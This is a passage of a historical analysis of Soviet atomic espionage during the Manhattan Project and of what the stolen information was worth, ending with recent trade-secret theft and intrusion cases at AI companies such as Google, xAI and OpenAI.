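MI5 could not use the decrypted cables in court without revealing Venona, and it found nothing incriminating in Fuchs's mail or telephone calls, so it needed him to confess. William Skardon, an interrogator, began a series of conversations with him, using a job that Fuchs's father had accepted in East Germany as a pretext. In December 1949 Skardon told Fuchs that MI5 knew he had spied. Fuchs denied it, but confessed in January 1950. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says he apparently believed he could go on working at Harwell.

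The police arrested him on February 2. His trial on March 1 took an hour and a half. He pleaded guilty to four charges under the Official Secrets Act and received 14 years, the maximum. He served about nine, moved to East Germany and died in 1988.

### The other spies at Los Alamos

Theodore Hall was a physics prodigy who graduated from Harvard at 18. His professors recommended him to the project, and he worked on the plutonium bomb. He was already a Communist, but a background check on someone so young had few years to examine. While on leave in New York in the fall of 1944, he looked for Soviet intelligence and had some trouble finding it. His college roommate made the first trip to New Mexico to collect his information. According to KGB records that Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, copied after the Cold War, Hall acted because he thought the Soviet Union was the only country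 that could be trusted with such a weapon and did not want others to be able to blackmail it.

Venona, the codebreaking program that also produced the evidence against Fuchs, led the FBI to Hall in the early 1950s. Hall stayed free because he admitted nothing under questioning and the government was unwilling to reveal its codebreaking in court, so it dropped the matter. The public learned about him only in 1995.

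David Greenglass was an Army machinist, assigned to Los Alamos in 1944 because of his trade. He made models of the explosive lenses that compressed the bomb's plutonium. Soviet intelligence recruited him through his family. His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who ran a large network of industrial spies, realized from a KGB briefing that the New Mexico project must be the atomic bomb. Rosenberg and his wife Ethel recruited Greenglass's wife Ruth, and she recruited her husband. Greenglass agreed willingly, and later said, "I was young, stupid, and immature, but I was a good Communist."

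According to Haynes, Army counterintelligence already knew that Rosenberg was a party member, so he could not safely visit New Mexico himself. A check on Greenglass's close relatives might have raised a warning. But the Army was filling technical posts from its ranks, and it gave Greenglass weekend passes to Albuquerque, where Ruth had rented an apartment.

The KGB's mistake exposed them. In 1945 it had nobody else to send to Greenglass, so it told Gold to see both him and Fuchs on one trip. After Fuchs described his courier in 1950, the FBI searched Gold's home and found a map of Santa Fe. Gold confessed and led the agents to the Albuquerque apartment, and Greenglass then named Rosenberg. Greenglass received 15 years. The Rosenbergs maintained their innocence, and the government executed them in June 1953. OSTI concludes that Ethel knew of her husband's spying and sometimes helped him.

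Oscar Seborer was unknown to the public until *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identified him from FBI files. He came from a family of New York Communists and had studied electrical engineering. The Army put him in the Special Engineer Detachment, the project's unit of technically trained soldiers, and sent him to Oak Ridge and then to Los Alamos in late 1944. He worked on the firing circuits for the bomb's detonators. Los Alamos National Laboratory says that his managers thought highly of him but that he had only a limited view of the whole weapon.

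Security vetting eventually flagged Seborer for his Communist associations, but none of the reviewers suspected espionage. In 1949 the commander of the Navy laboratory where he then worked recommended removing him as a security risk, but a review board overturned the recommendation. Seborer moved to another Navy office, where a former colleague reported him again. He resigned in June 1951 and left the country with his brother a month later. The FBI first heard of his espionage in 1954 and 1955 from Jack Childs, its informant in the American Communist Party. A party lawyer, Isidore Needleman, had told Childs that Seborer handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb".

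That claim may be exaggerated. A KGB message from 1947 says that Seborer's group had hardly been used. Klehr and Haynes think he may have supplied the GRU before the KGB took over the group, but they are certain only that he supplied something.

### Spies at other sites

The British physicist Alan Nunn May joined the Canadian reactor project. He held Communist beliefs, as did a significant number of other scientists Britain cleared during the war, because its priority was winning. He visited the Chicago laboratory several times in 1944 and met Groves on one of those trips. In February 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence what he had learned. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet code clerk who defected in Canada, exposed him later that year. Nunn May confessed in February 1946 and was sentenced to ten years in prison.

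Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian physicist who had studied under Enrico Fermi, also worked in Canada for the British program. The evidence against him is weaker. He moved to Britain in 1949 and defected to the Soviet Union with his family in 1950, a few months after Fuchs's arrest, but his defection does not prove that he had been a spy before it. OSTI states as fact that he had been passing information from Canada, citing a 1990 book co-written by Oleg Gordievsky, a former KGB officer. Coldspur's *Liverpool University* considers his guilt hardly in doubt, but says that one piece of intelligence about him has been lost. Pontecorvo always denied spying and never stood trial.

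Unlike all the others, George Koval was a trained Soviet agent before he entered the project. Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* traces his life from Sioux City, Iowa, where he was born to Communist parents. The family moved to the Soviet Union in 1932. Koval took a chemistry degree in Moscow, the GRU recruited him, and in 1940 he secretly returned to the United States through San Francisco. He worked for the GRU in New York under his real name. In 1943 the Army drafted him and, because he scored very well on its tests, sent him to study engineering. It then assigned him to Oak Ridge, which the GRU could not have planned.

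Koval became a health physics officer and measured radiation all over the site. The job gave him a top-secret clearance and access to almost every building. In June 1945 the Army moved him to a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, which was making part of the bomb's trigger.

His cover story was weak. He told colleagues that he was an orphan from New York, but one thought he sounded like an Iowan. Neighbors in Sioux City later told the FBI that he had spoken openly of his Communist beliefs as a boy, and the editor of a Yiddish newspaper had written in 1936 about the family's new life in the Soviet Union. A proper inquiry in his home town would probably have stopped him. Nobody seems to have made one until the FBI investigated in the mid-1950s, years after he sailed for Europe in 1948. It is unclear what prompted that investigation. President Putin publicly named him as a GRU agent in 2007.

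The project also missed Russell McNutt, a civil engineer whose father had helped found the Communist Party in Kansas. Rosenberg urged him to apply to Kellex, the contractor that designed the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, and Kellex hired him. The KGB wanted him to move to Tennessee, but he refused because he had a family and had invested in a summer resort in upstate New York.

### What the cases have in common

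| Spy | First known atomic spying | Authorities identified him | What led to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | 1941 or 1942 | 1949 | Decrypted cables |
| Theodore Hall | 1944 | Early 1950s | Decrypted cables |
| David Greenglass | 1944 or 1945 | 1950 | Gold's confession |
| Julius Rosenberg | 1944 | 1950 | Greenglass's confession |
| Alan Nunn May | 1945 | 1945 | A Soviet defector |
| Oscar Seborer | By 1945 | 1955 | An FBI informant |
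| George Koval | 1944 | Mid-1950s | Unclear |
| Bruno Pontecorvo | Disputed | Suspected from 1950 | His defection |

Only Nunn May was exposed within a year. Decrypted cables led investigators directly to Fuchs and Hall, and Fuchs's confession led them indirectly to Greenglass and Rosenberg. Without Venona, investigators might not have found any of these four. Routine vetting did not identify anyone in the table as a spy, although it eventually labeled Seborer a risk.

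Nearly all of the spies were committed Communists before they had access to the secrets, and money played little part in their motives. Guy Liddell of MI5 wrote of Fuchs, "His motive was ideological; his recruitment self-sought," and OSTI says that most of the atomic spies also volunteered. That is true of Fuchs and Hall, less so of Greenglass and McNutt, whom Rosenberg recruited, and not at all of Koval.

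Volunteers are hard for counterintelligence to detect because no foreign officer has to risk being seen approaching them. Until Hall went looking for the KGB, there was no contact to observe. The spies at Los Alamos also could not betray one another because, as OSTI notes, Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass did not know about each other's spying. This protection failed only when the KGB gave Fuchs and Greenglass the same courier.

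Some volunteers were caught. Joseph Weinberg, a former student of Oppenheimer's working on the project at Berkeley, took notes to Steve Nelson, the local Communist Party organizer, and offered to help the Soviet Union. The FBI had hidden a microphone in Nelson's house, and Weinberg lost his place on the project. Clarence Hiskey, the Chicago chemist, lost his place after investigators saw him meet a Soviet officer. The authorities had already let both men into the project, and caught them by watching whom they met.

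### Whether better vetting would have worked

OSTI thinks it "highly unlikely" that anyone could have kept Soviet spies out of the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union already had a large spy network in the United States, and many Americans sympathized with Communism. Stricter screening would have stopped some of the spies, but others could have taken their place, and the Soviet Union needed only a few.

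The British files make the failure to stop Fuchs harder to excuse, because Hughes and Serpell had both correctly identified the danger from information MI5 already had. Officials could have stopped him by deciding that a former Communist activist should not have access to the most secret work of the war. They did not need a confession or a decrypted cable to do so. Koval, too, would probably have failed a thorough check of his past.

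These two views can be reconciled because OSTI is asking whether the project could have kept out every spy, while the critics are asking only about Fuchs. The project probably could have kept him out, but Hall, who also had access to the plutonium bomb, would still have been at Los Alamos.

Excluding Fuchs would also have deprived the Allies of a valuable scientist. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he was important to the development of the implosion bomb, and nobody there knew more about it. Peierls had wanted him enough to argue with officials about secrecy. Nobody can say how long the work would have taken without him, and the Theoretical Division had other very able people. But in 1943 the Allies believed they might be racing Germany, so even a short delay looked dangerous.

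The project would have lost more if the authorities had barred everyone with Communist ties. Such ties were common among physicists, and a ban could have excluded Oppenheimer as well as Fuchs. MI5's officers were wrong about Fuchs, but they had to choose quickly among people with similar records and had no reliable way to tell who would pass on secrets.

Instead of excluding Fuchs, the Army could have watched him as it watched Oppenheimer, if MI5 had told Groves what it knew. Fuchs was meeting Gold in New York in early 1944, so agents could have observed their meetings, whereas there was nothing to observe in 1947. Surveillance might still have failed, because the agents would have had no particular reason to suspect Gold, an American chemist.

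Investigators were also concentrating on other countries, and rivalry between the Army and the FBI made this worse. A better questionnaire would not have solved either problem. Haynes says German espionage was the investigators' first priority, with Japan and Italy next and the Soviet Union fourth. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Groves did not trust the FBI to check his scientists and preferred Army officers, and Haynes says the FBI took a couple of years to work out that the project existed.

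### The spies without names

The known cases are a minimum. Venona recovered only some of the cables, and several codenames in them have never been matched to a person. OSTI describes a physicist codenamed MAR who began supplying information in 1943 and moved that October to Hanford, where the project made plutonium. If that account is right, a spy who is still unidentified worked at a major site.

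Later evidence has probably explained a few of the others. OSTI lists QUANTUM, a source who provided secrets about gaseous diffusion in the summer of 1943, as a mystery. Haynes says the physicist Boris Podolsky, who was not on the project but had heard about it from colleagues, gave the Soviet Embassy a memorandum on the same subject that year. Podolsky wanted a senior scientific post in the Soviet Union, and the KGB lost interest in him. Brown's *The Viennese Connection* used newly released files to identify another atomic spy in Britain, the Austrian Communist Engelbert Broda.

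The Soviet side has also put out false leads. In the early 1990s KGB veterans published memoirs about a Los Alamos spy called Perseus. Klehr and Haynes conclude that he never existed, and that Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive and had not been publicly exposed.

The largest gap concerns the GRU. Haynes says that historians know almost nothing about its atomic operations beyond a few cases such as Koval's, because far less has leaked from its archives than from the KGB's. Even full access to the archives might not identify every spy. In the summer of 1944, a stranger left a package of secret Manhattan Project documents at the Soviet consulate in New York and hurried away. Soviet intelligence tried to find and recruit him but never learned who he was.

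## What the stolen information was worth to the Soviet Union

The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, was virtually identical in design to the one the United States had tested in New Mexico four years earlier, according to OSTI. Historians agree that the Soviet designers copied it from stolen information, but disagree about how much time the copying saved, and at least one doubts that it saved any.

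### What Moscow received

Spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, according to *Spies*, a 2009 book by Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev. Page counts are a poor guide to value. In an interview with Higgins for *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, Yuli Khariton, the chief Soviet bomb designer, remembered one item, a cross-section of the American prototype, as particularly helpful.

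| Information | Known or probable suppliers | What it told Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| A British report of 1941 on a uranium bomb | John Cairncross | A bomb needed kilograms of material, not tons, and was possible within a few years |
| The implosion concept and a description of the plutonium bomb | Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass | How to make a bomb from plutonium |
| Properties of plutonium | Fuchs | The simpler gun method would not work with it |
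| Ways of separating uranium isotopes | Fuchs, Hall | Which processes the Americans were trying |
| Plans for the Oak Ridge plant | Russell McNutt | How to separate isotopes on an industrial scale |
| Data on the Canadian reactor | Alan Nunn May | How the Allies were building a heavy-water reactor |
| Small samples | Nunn May (uranium), Greenglass (part of the bomb's trigger) | Specimens to examine |

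The United States built two kinds of bomb. The gun type fired one piece of uranium into another and needed a rare form, or isotope, of uranium. The implosion type used explosives to squeeze a core of plutonium, which reactors make from uranium. Plutonium atoms split on their own too often for the gun method to work. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to measure, so this problem was new to them, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

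Some of the spying produced little of value. *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021) concludes that Soviet espionage in Canada revealed nothing directly relevant to weapon design, although a courier delivered Nunn May's uranium sample to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police.

### Two sources for one design

The British report reached Moscow in October 1941, and nobody acted on it. German troops were advancing on the city, and Beria, according to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*, thought the British and Americans probably wanted to lead the Soviet Union into a costly dead end. The Independent quotes his warning to an intelligence adviser: "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar." Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who later led the Soviet project, first saw the report about a year after it arrived.

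Fuchs sent a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Khariton told Higgins that he and his colleagues had sketches but not all the calculations, and that they repeated the American work to make sure nobody was deceiving them. Hall's information was less detailed, but he also worked at Los Alamos and did not know that Fuchs was a spy. To plant a false design, the Americans would have had to mislead or control both men. Even if both reported truthfully, they would have passed on any mistakes made at Los Alamos, but the successful test in New Mexico removed that risk for the plutonium bomb.

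The Soviet scientists wanted certainty because they feared what would happen to them if their test failed. They told a story that Beria had drawn up a list of who would be shot and who would go to prison. Holloway doubts the list existed but gives other evidence of Beria's distrust. Shortly after the 1949 explosion, Beria asked a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 whether this one had looked the same. Khariton's group had been working on its own design and was reluctant to abandon it, but the scientists copied the American bomb first because they already knew it worked.

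### Estimates of the time saved

Estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet bomb program range from none to three years. OSTI says espionage probably hastened the Soviet bomb "by at least 12-18 months." It gives no calculation and refers readers to Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) and a history of the KGB by Christopher Andrew and Vasili Mitrokhin.

Holloway's own figure is higher. He wrote in that book that, on the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which makes the saving two to three years. He based this expert judgment on the strength of Soviet physics and radiochemistry and the competence of Soviet engineers, not on a model. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reported his view more loosely, as "months or even years."

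Khariton also said that the stolen plans had brought the test forward by "two or three years." He gave the interview partly because he was angry at former KGB officers who credited spies with the Russian hydrogen bomb. He therefore had a reason to play down espionage, which makes his admission about the first bomb more believable. But he was 89 and recalling events of the 1940s, and he may have overstated the time saved because he had supported the decision to copy.

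Other writers give lower figures. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) says "one or perhaps two years," and in 1994 the Federation of American Scientists cited estimates of about two years. Neither source explains the basis for its figure, so they add little independent support.

The historian Michael Gordin thinks it an open question whether the Soviet Union saved any time. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), he points to the labor that Soviet scientists spent on checking and adapting what the spies sent, though he accepts that they "surely saved much uncertainty." He is right that the stolen information did not spare the scientists all the work that had gone into producing it. However, checking a finished design is usually easier than inventing one, and the scientists would have had to check a design of their own too.

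Soviet witnesses had reputations to defend when they judged the value of the stolen information. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes a bitter dispute in 1990s Russia over whether scientists or intelligence officers deserved the credit. Pavel Sudoplatov, a former intelligence officer, said that an approach to the physicist Niels Bohr had been essential to starting the first Soviet reactor, a claim the Wilson Center dismisses as fantasy. Kurchatov's reports are better evidence because he wrote them while he was using the stolen material. He told Mikhail Pervukhin, a senior official, that the material provided "very important guidelines for our research."

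Several dates allow a rough check on the estimates:

- In 1951 Khariton's team tested a bomb of its own design, which he said was much smaller than the American one and twice as powerful. Without the stolen plans the team might have finished it sooner, because it would not have stopped to make a copy. It might also have finished later, without the experience of building the first bomb.
- Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway says that with an earlier supply the first Soviet bomb would have been the simpler gun type. Even if nobody had solved implosion, then, the Soviet Union could have had a weapon soon after 1951, unless its enrichment plants also depended on stolen information.
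- In 1946 the American physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted that another country would need about five years, which pointed to 1951. According to Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the forecasts of the time did not explicitly allow for Soviet spying. They also did not anticipate how hard Stalin would drive his economy, so the true date without espionage may have been earlier.

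All this fits a saving of about two years, but would not rule out one year or three.

Those years may have affected Stalin's decision on Korea. He refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev argue that he agreed partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the United States from intervening. If so, he was relying on a single test more than on an arsenal. Khariton suggested that a shortage of plutonium had left the Soviet Union with no bombs between the tests of 1949 and 1951.

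### What the spies could not supply

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find uranium for a bomb. General Groves had set out to corner the supply, and Gordin says the trust Groves used controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo. American wartime aid to the Soviet Union had included very little uranium. *Notes on Dark Sun* lists one kilogram of the metal and a few hundred pounds each of several compounds.

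Khariton and a colleague searched occupied Germany in 1945 and found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The bomb may not have come a full year sooner as a result, but this one find perhaps saved as much time as the lower estimates for all the spies combined. In 1946 prospectors found large uranium deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany, and Eastern Europe then supplied most of the uranium for the early project.

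According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet program in 1951, over four times as many as the Manhattan Project employed at its peak. About 200,000 of them mined in Eastern Europe, and more than 100,000 prospected and mined in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction, and only about 100,000 in the laboratories and plants. Stalin could also take heavy industry from the countries he occupied and disregard the needs of civilians. Rudolf Peierls, who had brought Fuchs into the British project, wrote in a 1995 review for The New York Review of Books that prisoners mined uranium in Central Asia and put up the building for the plutonium reactor.

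The Soviet Union also had physicists who could use what the spies sent. In 1941 Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium, though the German invasion kept them from publishing the result. They had reached one of the British report's main conclusions on their own. Kurchatov could use stolen figures to check Soviet calculations and to decide what his teams should try next.

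The value of the bomb design itself is harder to estimate, because the designers may have spent much of the time waiting for plutonium. Kurchatov originally promised bombs for 1947, but production fell behind, and operators had to shut down the first plutonium reactor because of problems with it. If the designers would have had to wait anyway, a slower design effort might not have delayed the bomb.

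But espionage also affected the choice of which material to produce. Spies had told Moscow that plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb and that implosion could solve the problem. Without that knowledge, the Soviet project might have made plutonium without a bomb design that could use it, while its enriched uranium was still two years away. The implosion secret was valuable largely because it let the Soviet Union build a bomb from plutonium, the material it could make first.

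### The Smyth Report

On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released an official history of the Manhattan Project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. People soon called it the Smyth Report. The Army printed about 1,000 copies, and Princeton University Press published its own edition in September.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, contrasts Smyth's and Groves's reasons for publishing the report. Smyth thought citizens needed the facts to decide on nuclear policy. Groves wanted an approved account that would show everyone the limit of what they could say, because tens of thousands of former employees were returning to ordinary life and journalists were investigating. In his foreword, Groves threatened anyone who disclosed more with severe penalties under the Espionage Act. He also had Smyth name more participants,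 because he feared scientists and contractors who felt overlooked would reveal secrets while claiming credit.

Groves thought the Soviet Union could easily learn the broad outline from newspapers, so he concentrated on protecting the details. His reviewers allowed the basic nuclear physics but cut implosion, plutonium metallurgy and much of the chemistry. Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources, received two paragraphs.

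The Soviet government quickly had the report translated. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist, examined the Russian edition in 1948 and found evidence that the translators had read the report very closely. The Army's version contained a sentence, omitted from the Princeton edition, about an unforeseen effect that nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from running. The translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition but included the sentence. They had evidently compared the two versions, and the deletion may have drawn their attention to the problem that American officials hoped they would miss.

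According to Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Soviet engineers used the report as a general guide to isotope separation methods, a checklist of problems to solve, and a primer for the thousands of engineers and workers the government was drafting into the project. The report showed how large the American effort had been and hinted at which approaches had succeeded. Its omissions suggested that some approaches had probably failed.

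Groves's critics thought he was protecting the wrong things. They argued that a rival who knew the general outline of the American program would save time, because it could concentrate on the methods that had worked and find out the details as it went along. Gordin judges that, in the circumstances of the late 1940s, these critics were "more right than wrong." Neither side knew how many of the details Soviet spies had already supplied.

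The Smyth Report could reach far more people than the stolen papers. Kurchatov had to hide where his intelligence came from, and he shared only some of it, mainly with Khariton. Many scientists credited him with remarkable intuition or assumed that another secret Soviet group had been working on the same problem. But an engineer at a uranium plant could study the report openly. It did not contain the implosion design, however, which the Soviets got only from spies.

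The stolen and published information complemented each other, so nobody can neatly divide the time saved between them. A scientist who says that American information saved two years may be counting some of what the United States published. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had also shown that atomic bombs worked, which Higgins calls the most important secret.

### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to make light nuclei fuse, and it can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs of 1945. In April 1946 Fuchs attended a conference at Los Alamos on the classical Super, an early hydrogen bomb design by the physicist Edward Teller. He passed an account of it to the Soviet Union in 1948.

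Bethe, who had been Fuchs's superior at Los Alamos, thought Fuchs's information on the hydrogen bomb was worse than useless. He gave his reasons in a secret 1952 memorandum, which Hirsch and Mathews obtained. Calculations in 1950 had shown that every important point of the 1946 program was wrong. If Soviet scientists had started from Fuchs's information, Bethe wrote, "it must have led to the same failure." Bethe thought the design that worked, which Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam devised in 1951, resulted from a series of accidents. However, *"Different minds" in the H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) quotes him as having no doubt that Fuchs had "very much helped" the Soviet fission bomb.

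Teller replied that the discovery had not been accidental and that Soviet scientists could have reached it by modifying the early ideas. He also feared that Fuchs had told the Soviets about radiation implosion, a concept discussed at the 1946 conference that became central to the successful design.

Soviet records later gave some support to both Bethe and Teller. Soviet scientists worked on their version of the classical Super until early 1954 without getting a practicable bomb, as Bethe would have expected, according to Holloway's summary of a study by German Goncharov, a Russian weapons physicist with access to closed archives. Fuchs told the FBI that he had not passed on the idea of radiation implosion, but he had, as Teller feared. Soviet scientists did not see its significance in the late 1940s, and neither did Teller or Ulam. Goncharov still counts it among the ideas available to Soviet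 physicists, and he concludes that by 1950 they had as many ideas as the Americans, from both intelligence and their own work.

Espionage probably also first drew Soviet attention to the hydrogen bomb. *The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory* (2012) suggests that the idea behind a Soviet proposal of December 1945 came from intelligence, but treats the calculations as original.

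In 1948 two Soviet groups were studying the hydrogen bomb. Zeldovich's group received Fuchs's material, and Igor Tamm's did not. Andrei Sakharov, who worked under Tamm, proposed a different design, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) puts its power at 20 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. The stolen ideas did not put Zeldovich's group ahead, though two groups are too few to prove that the ideas held it back.

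In November 1955, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that worked on the same principle as the Teller-Ulam design, and some writers have looked for another leak to explain it. Hirsch and Mathews suggest that Soviet scientists could have learned the principle by analyzing fallout from the first American test in 1952, which Bethe thought probable. Holloway, drawing on documents released later, says they did not work out the design that way. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) reports Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman's claim that a second spy at Los Alamos passed on the secret. Historians called their case sketchy but worth investigating.

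President Truman's public announcement that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb had a clearer effect on the Soviet program than anything Fuchs sent. In the summer of 1949, leading Soviet physicists had recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb, but Beria was preoccupied with the first atomic test and did nothing. Truman made his announcement on January 31, 1950. Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them within a month.

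### When stolen knowledge helps a rival

A stolen secret is most useful when it is correct and the recipient can tell that it is. A tested design is therefore worth more than a promising plan whose inventors have not yet found its faults. The recipient also needs its own experts, because people who do not understand the subject may reject good information as readily as they accept bad information.

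The secret also has to help with whatever is holding the recipient back. Better instructions do little for a country short of raw materials, factories or skilled workers, unless they show it how to manage with what it has. They are worth even less if the recipient was about to find the answer anyway or could read it in a published report. And they have to reach the people doing the work, which is difficult when the recipient must hide the theft from its own staff.

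Copying has drawbacks even when all of this is in place. In November 1945 Peter Kapitsa, one of the leading Soviet physicists, complained to Stalin that the project was repeating the Americans' long and expensive route instead of finding its own. The smaller and more powerful bomb of 1951 suggests he had a point. But Stalin wanted a bomb as soon as possible, and the American design was the one his scientists could be sure would explode.

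## Arrests, court cases and known intrusions at AI companies

The public record on AI companies comes mostly from the firms that lost something and from US prosecutors, whereas historians of the Soviet bomb can read what Soviet scientists wrote about the secrets they received. The main cases are the criminal conviction of a Google engineer, a civil suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against one of its first engineers, a hacker's intrusion at OpenAI in 2023, and a criminal charge against an OpenAI engineer in October 2026. A jury found that the Google engineer had meant to help China, but the judge overturned that finding. Nobody has proved in court that a foreign government was behind any of the other cases.

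### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 to help develop the supercomputing data centers where the company trains large AI models. Three years later he began copying confidential documents. He pasted their text into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. By the spring of 2023 he had transferred 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages.

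According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), the files covered Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. They described the infrastructure for training models, not the models themselves. Google had designed some of the chips partly to rely less on Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. US rules restrict China's access to the most advanced chips, so Chinese companies are looking for their own alternatives and could have used such designs.

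While Ding was copying the files, Rongshu, an early-stage Chinese technology company, offered to make him its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large models. Prosecutors said documents showed plans to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform for China's needs. Ding also applied to a talent program sponsored by the Chinese government.

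Google took about 19 months to discover the copying. According to the March 2024 indictment, Google noticed in December 2023 that Ding was uploading files, and he told an investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his own work. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It searched his earlier activity only after that, and found the uploads that had begun in May 2022. By then he had downloaded the files to his own computer.

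In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said that he had stolen the material for the benefit of China. Judge Vince Chhabria later ruled that prosecutors had not proved this.

Both crimes involve stealing a trade secret. For economic espionage, prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for it. The foreign government does not have to know about the theft. Ding argued early in the case that economic espionage required a government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, but Courthouse News reports that Chhabria rejected the argument because the statute does not require this. An engineer who stole secrets on his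 own initiative, hoping to offer them to a government later, could therefore be guilty.

The espionage convictions failed because Ding had finished uploading the files by the spring of 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from that September and October. Judge Chhabria told prosecutors it was "very hard for me to conclude that he had that intent in April." They replied that Ding could have had the plan as early as May 2022, and that downloading the files in December 2023 was part of the same crime. But Chhabria said they had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed the problem with a few sentences at trial.

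In August Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions and upheld the seven for theft, as The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports. He found that the evidence could not prove what Ding intended when he took the files. He did not rule out that Ding had a connection with the Chinese government or meant to help it at some point. The Justice Department did not immediately say whether it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

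On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, which was $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) and $25,000 according to Business Today. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison.

### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

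In August 2025 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Xuechen Li, who had just left the company. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating a California law on computer access and committing fraud. It alleged that he meant to take the company's "entire code base" to a new job at OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Breaks Ground in Trade Secrets Suit* (2025) called this the first trade-secrets suit to allege that an employee stole generative AI code.

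According to xAI, Li quit suddenly, three days after selling about $7 million of his stock in the company. xAI said it discovered the copying within weeks, when it reviewed logs from its security software. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's claim that Li admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets and tried to cover his tracks. By mid-September 2025, Li had not responded to these allegations in court filings.

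xAI then sued OpenAI too, accusing it of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, and on June 15 she dismissed a revised version for good. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that its engineers knew he might have done so, according to ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Lin reasoned that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) adds. Her ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not settle whether Li took anything.

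Li is accused of taking an employer's code to an American competitor, and none of the allegations involve a foreign government. The case matters for espionage because a lab's defenses have to stop employees from taking code, whoever receives it.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The New York Times reported this in July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

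OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the hack in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and therefore not a threat to national security.

A company cannot easily tell on its own whether a hacker works for a government. Government hackers often pose as criminals or hobbyists, and intelligence agencies can compare an intrusion with others that the victim has never heard of. OpenAI may have been right that its intruder did not work for a government, but because it did not report the intrusion to the FBI at the time, it lost a chance to have investigators check that conclusion.

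The stolen details could also have been valuable even though the hacker never reached the models. Engineers discussing a new technique may explain why it works and what they tried first, which a copy of the finished code would not show. How much the hacker learned depends on the forum's contents, which OpenAI has not published.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room that he had no permission to enter. Company leaders used the room for meetings, some with government officials, and discussed unpublished research there. Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November.

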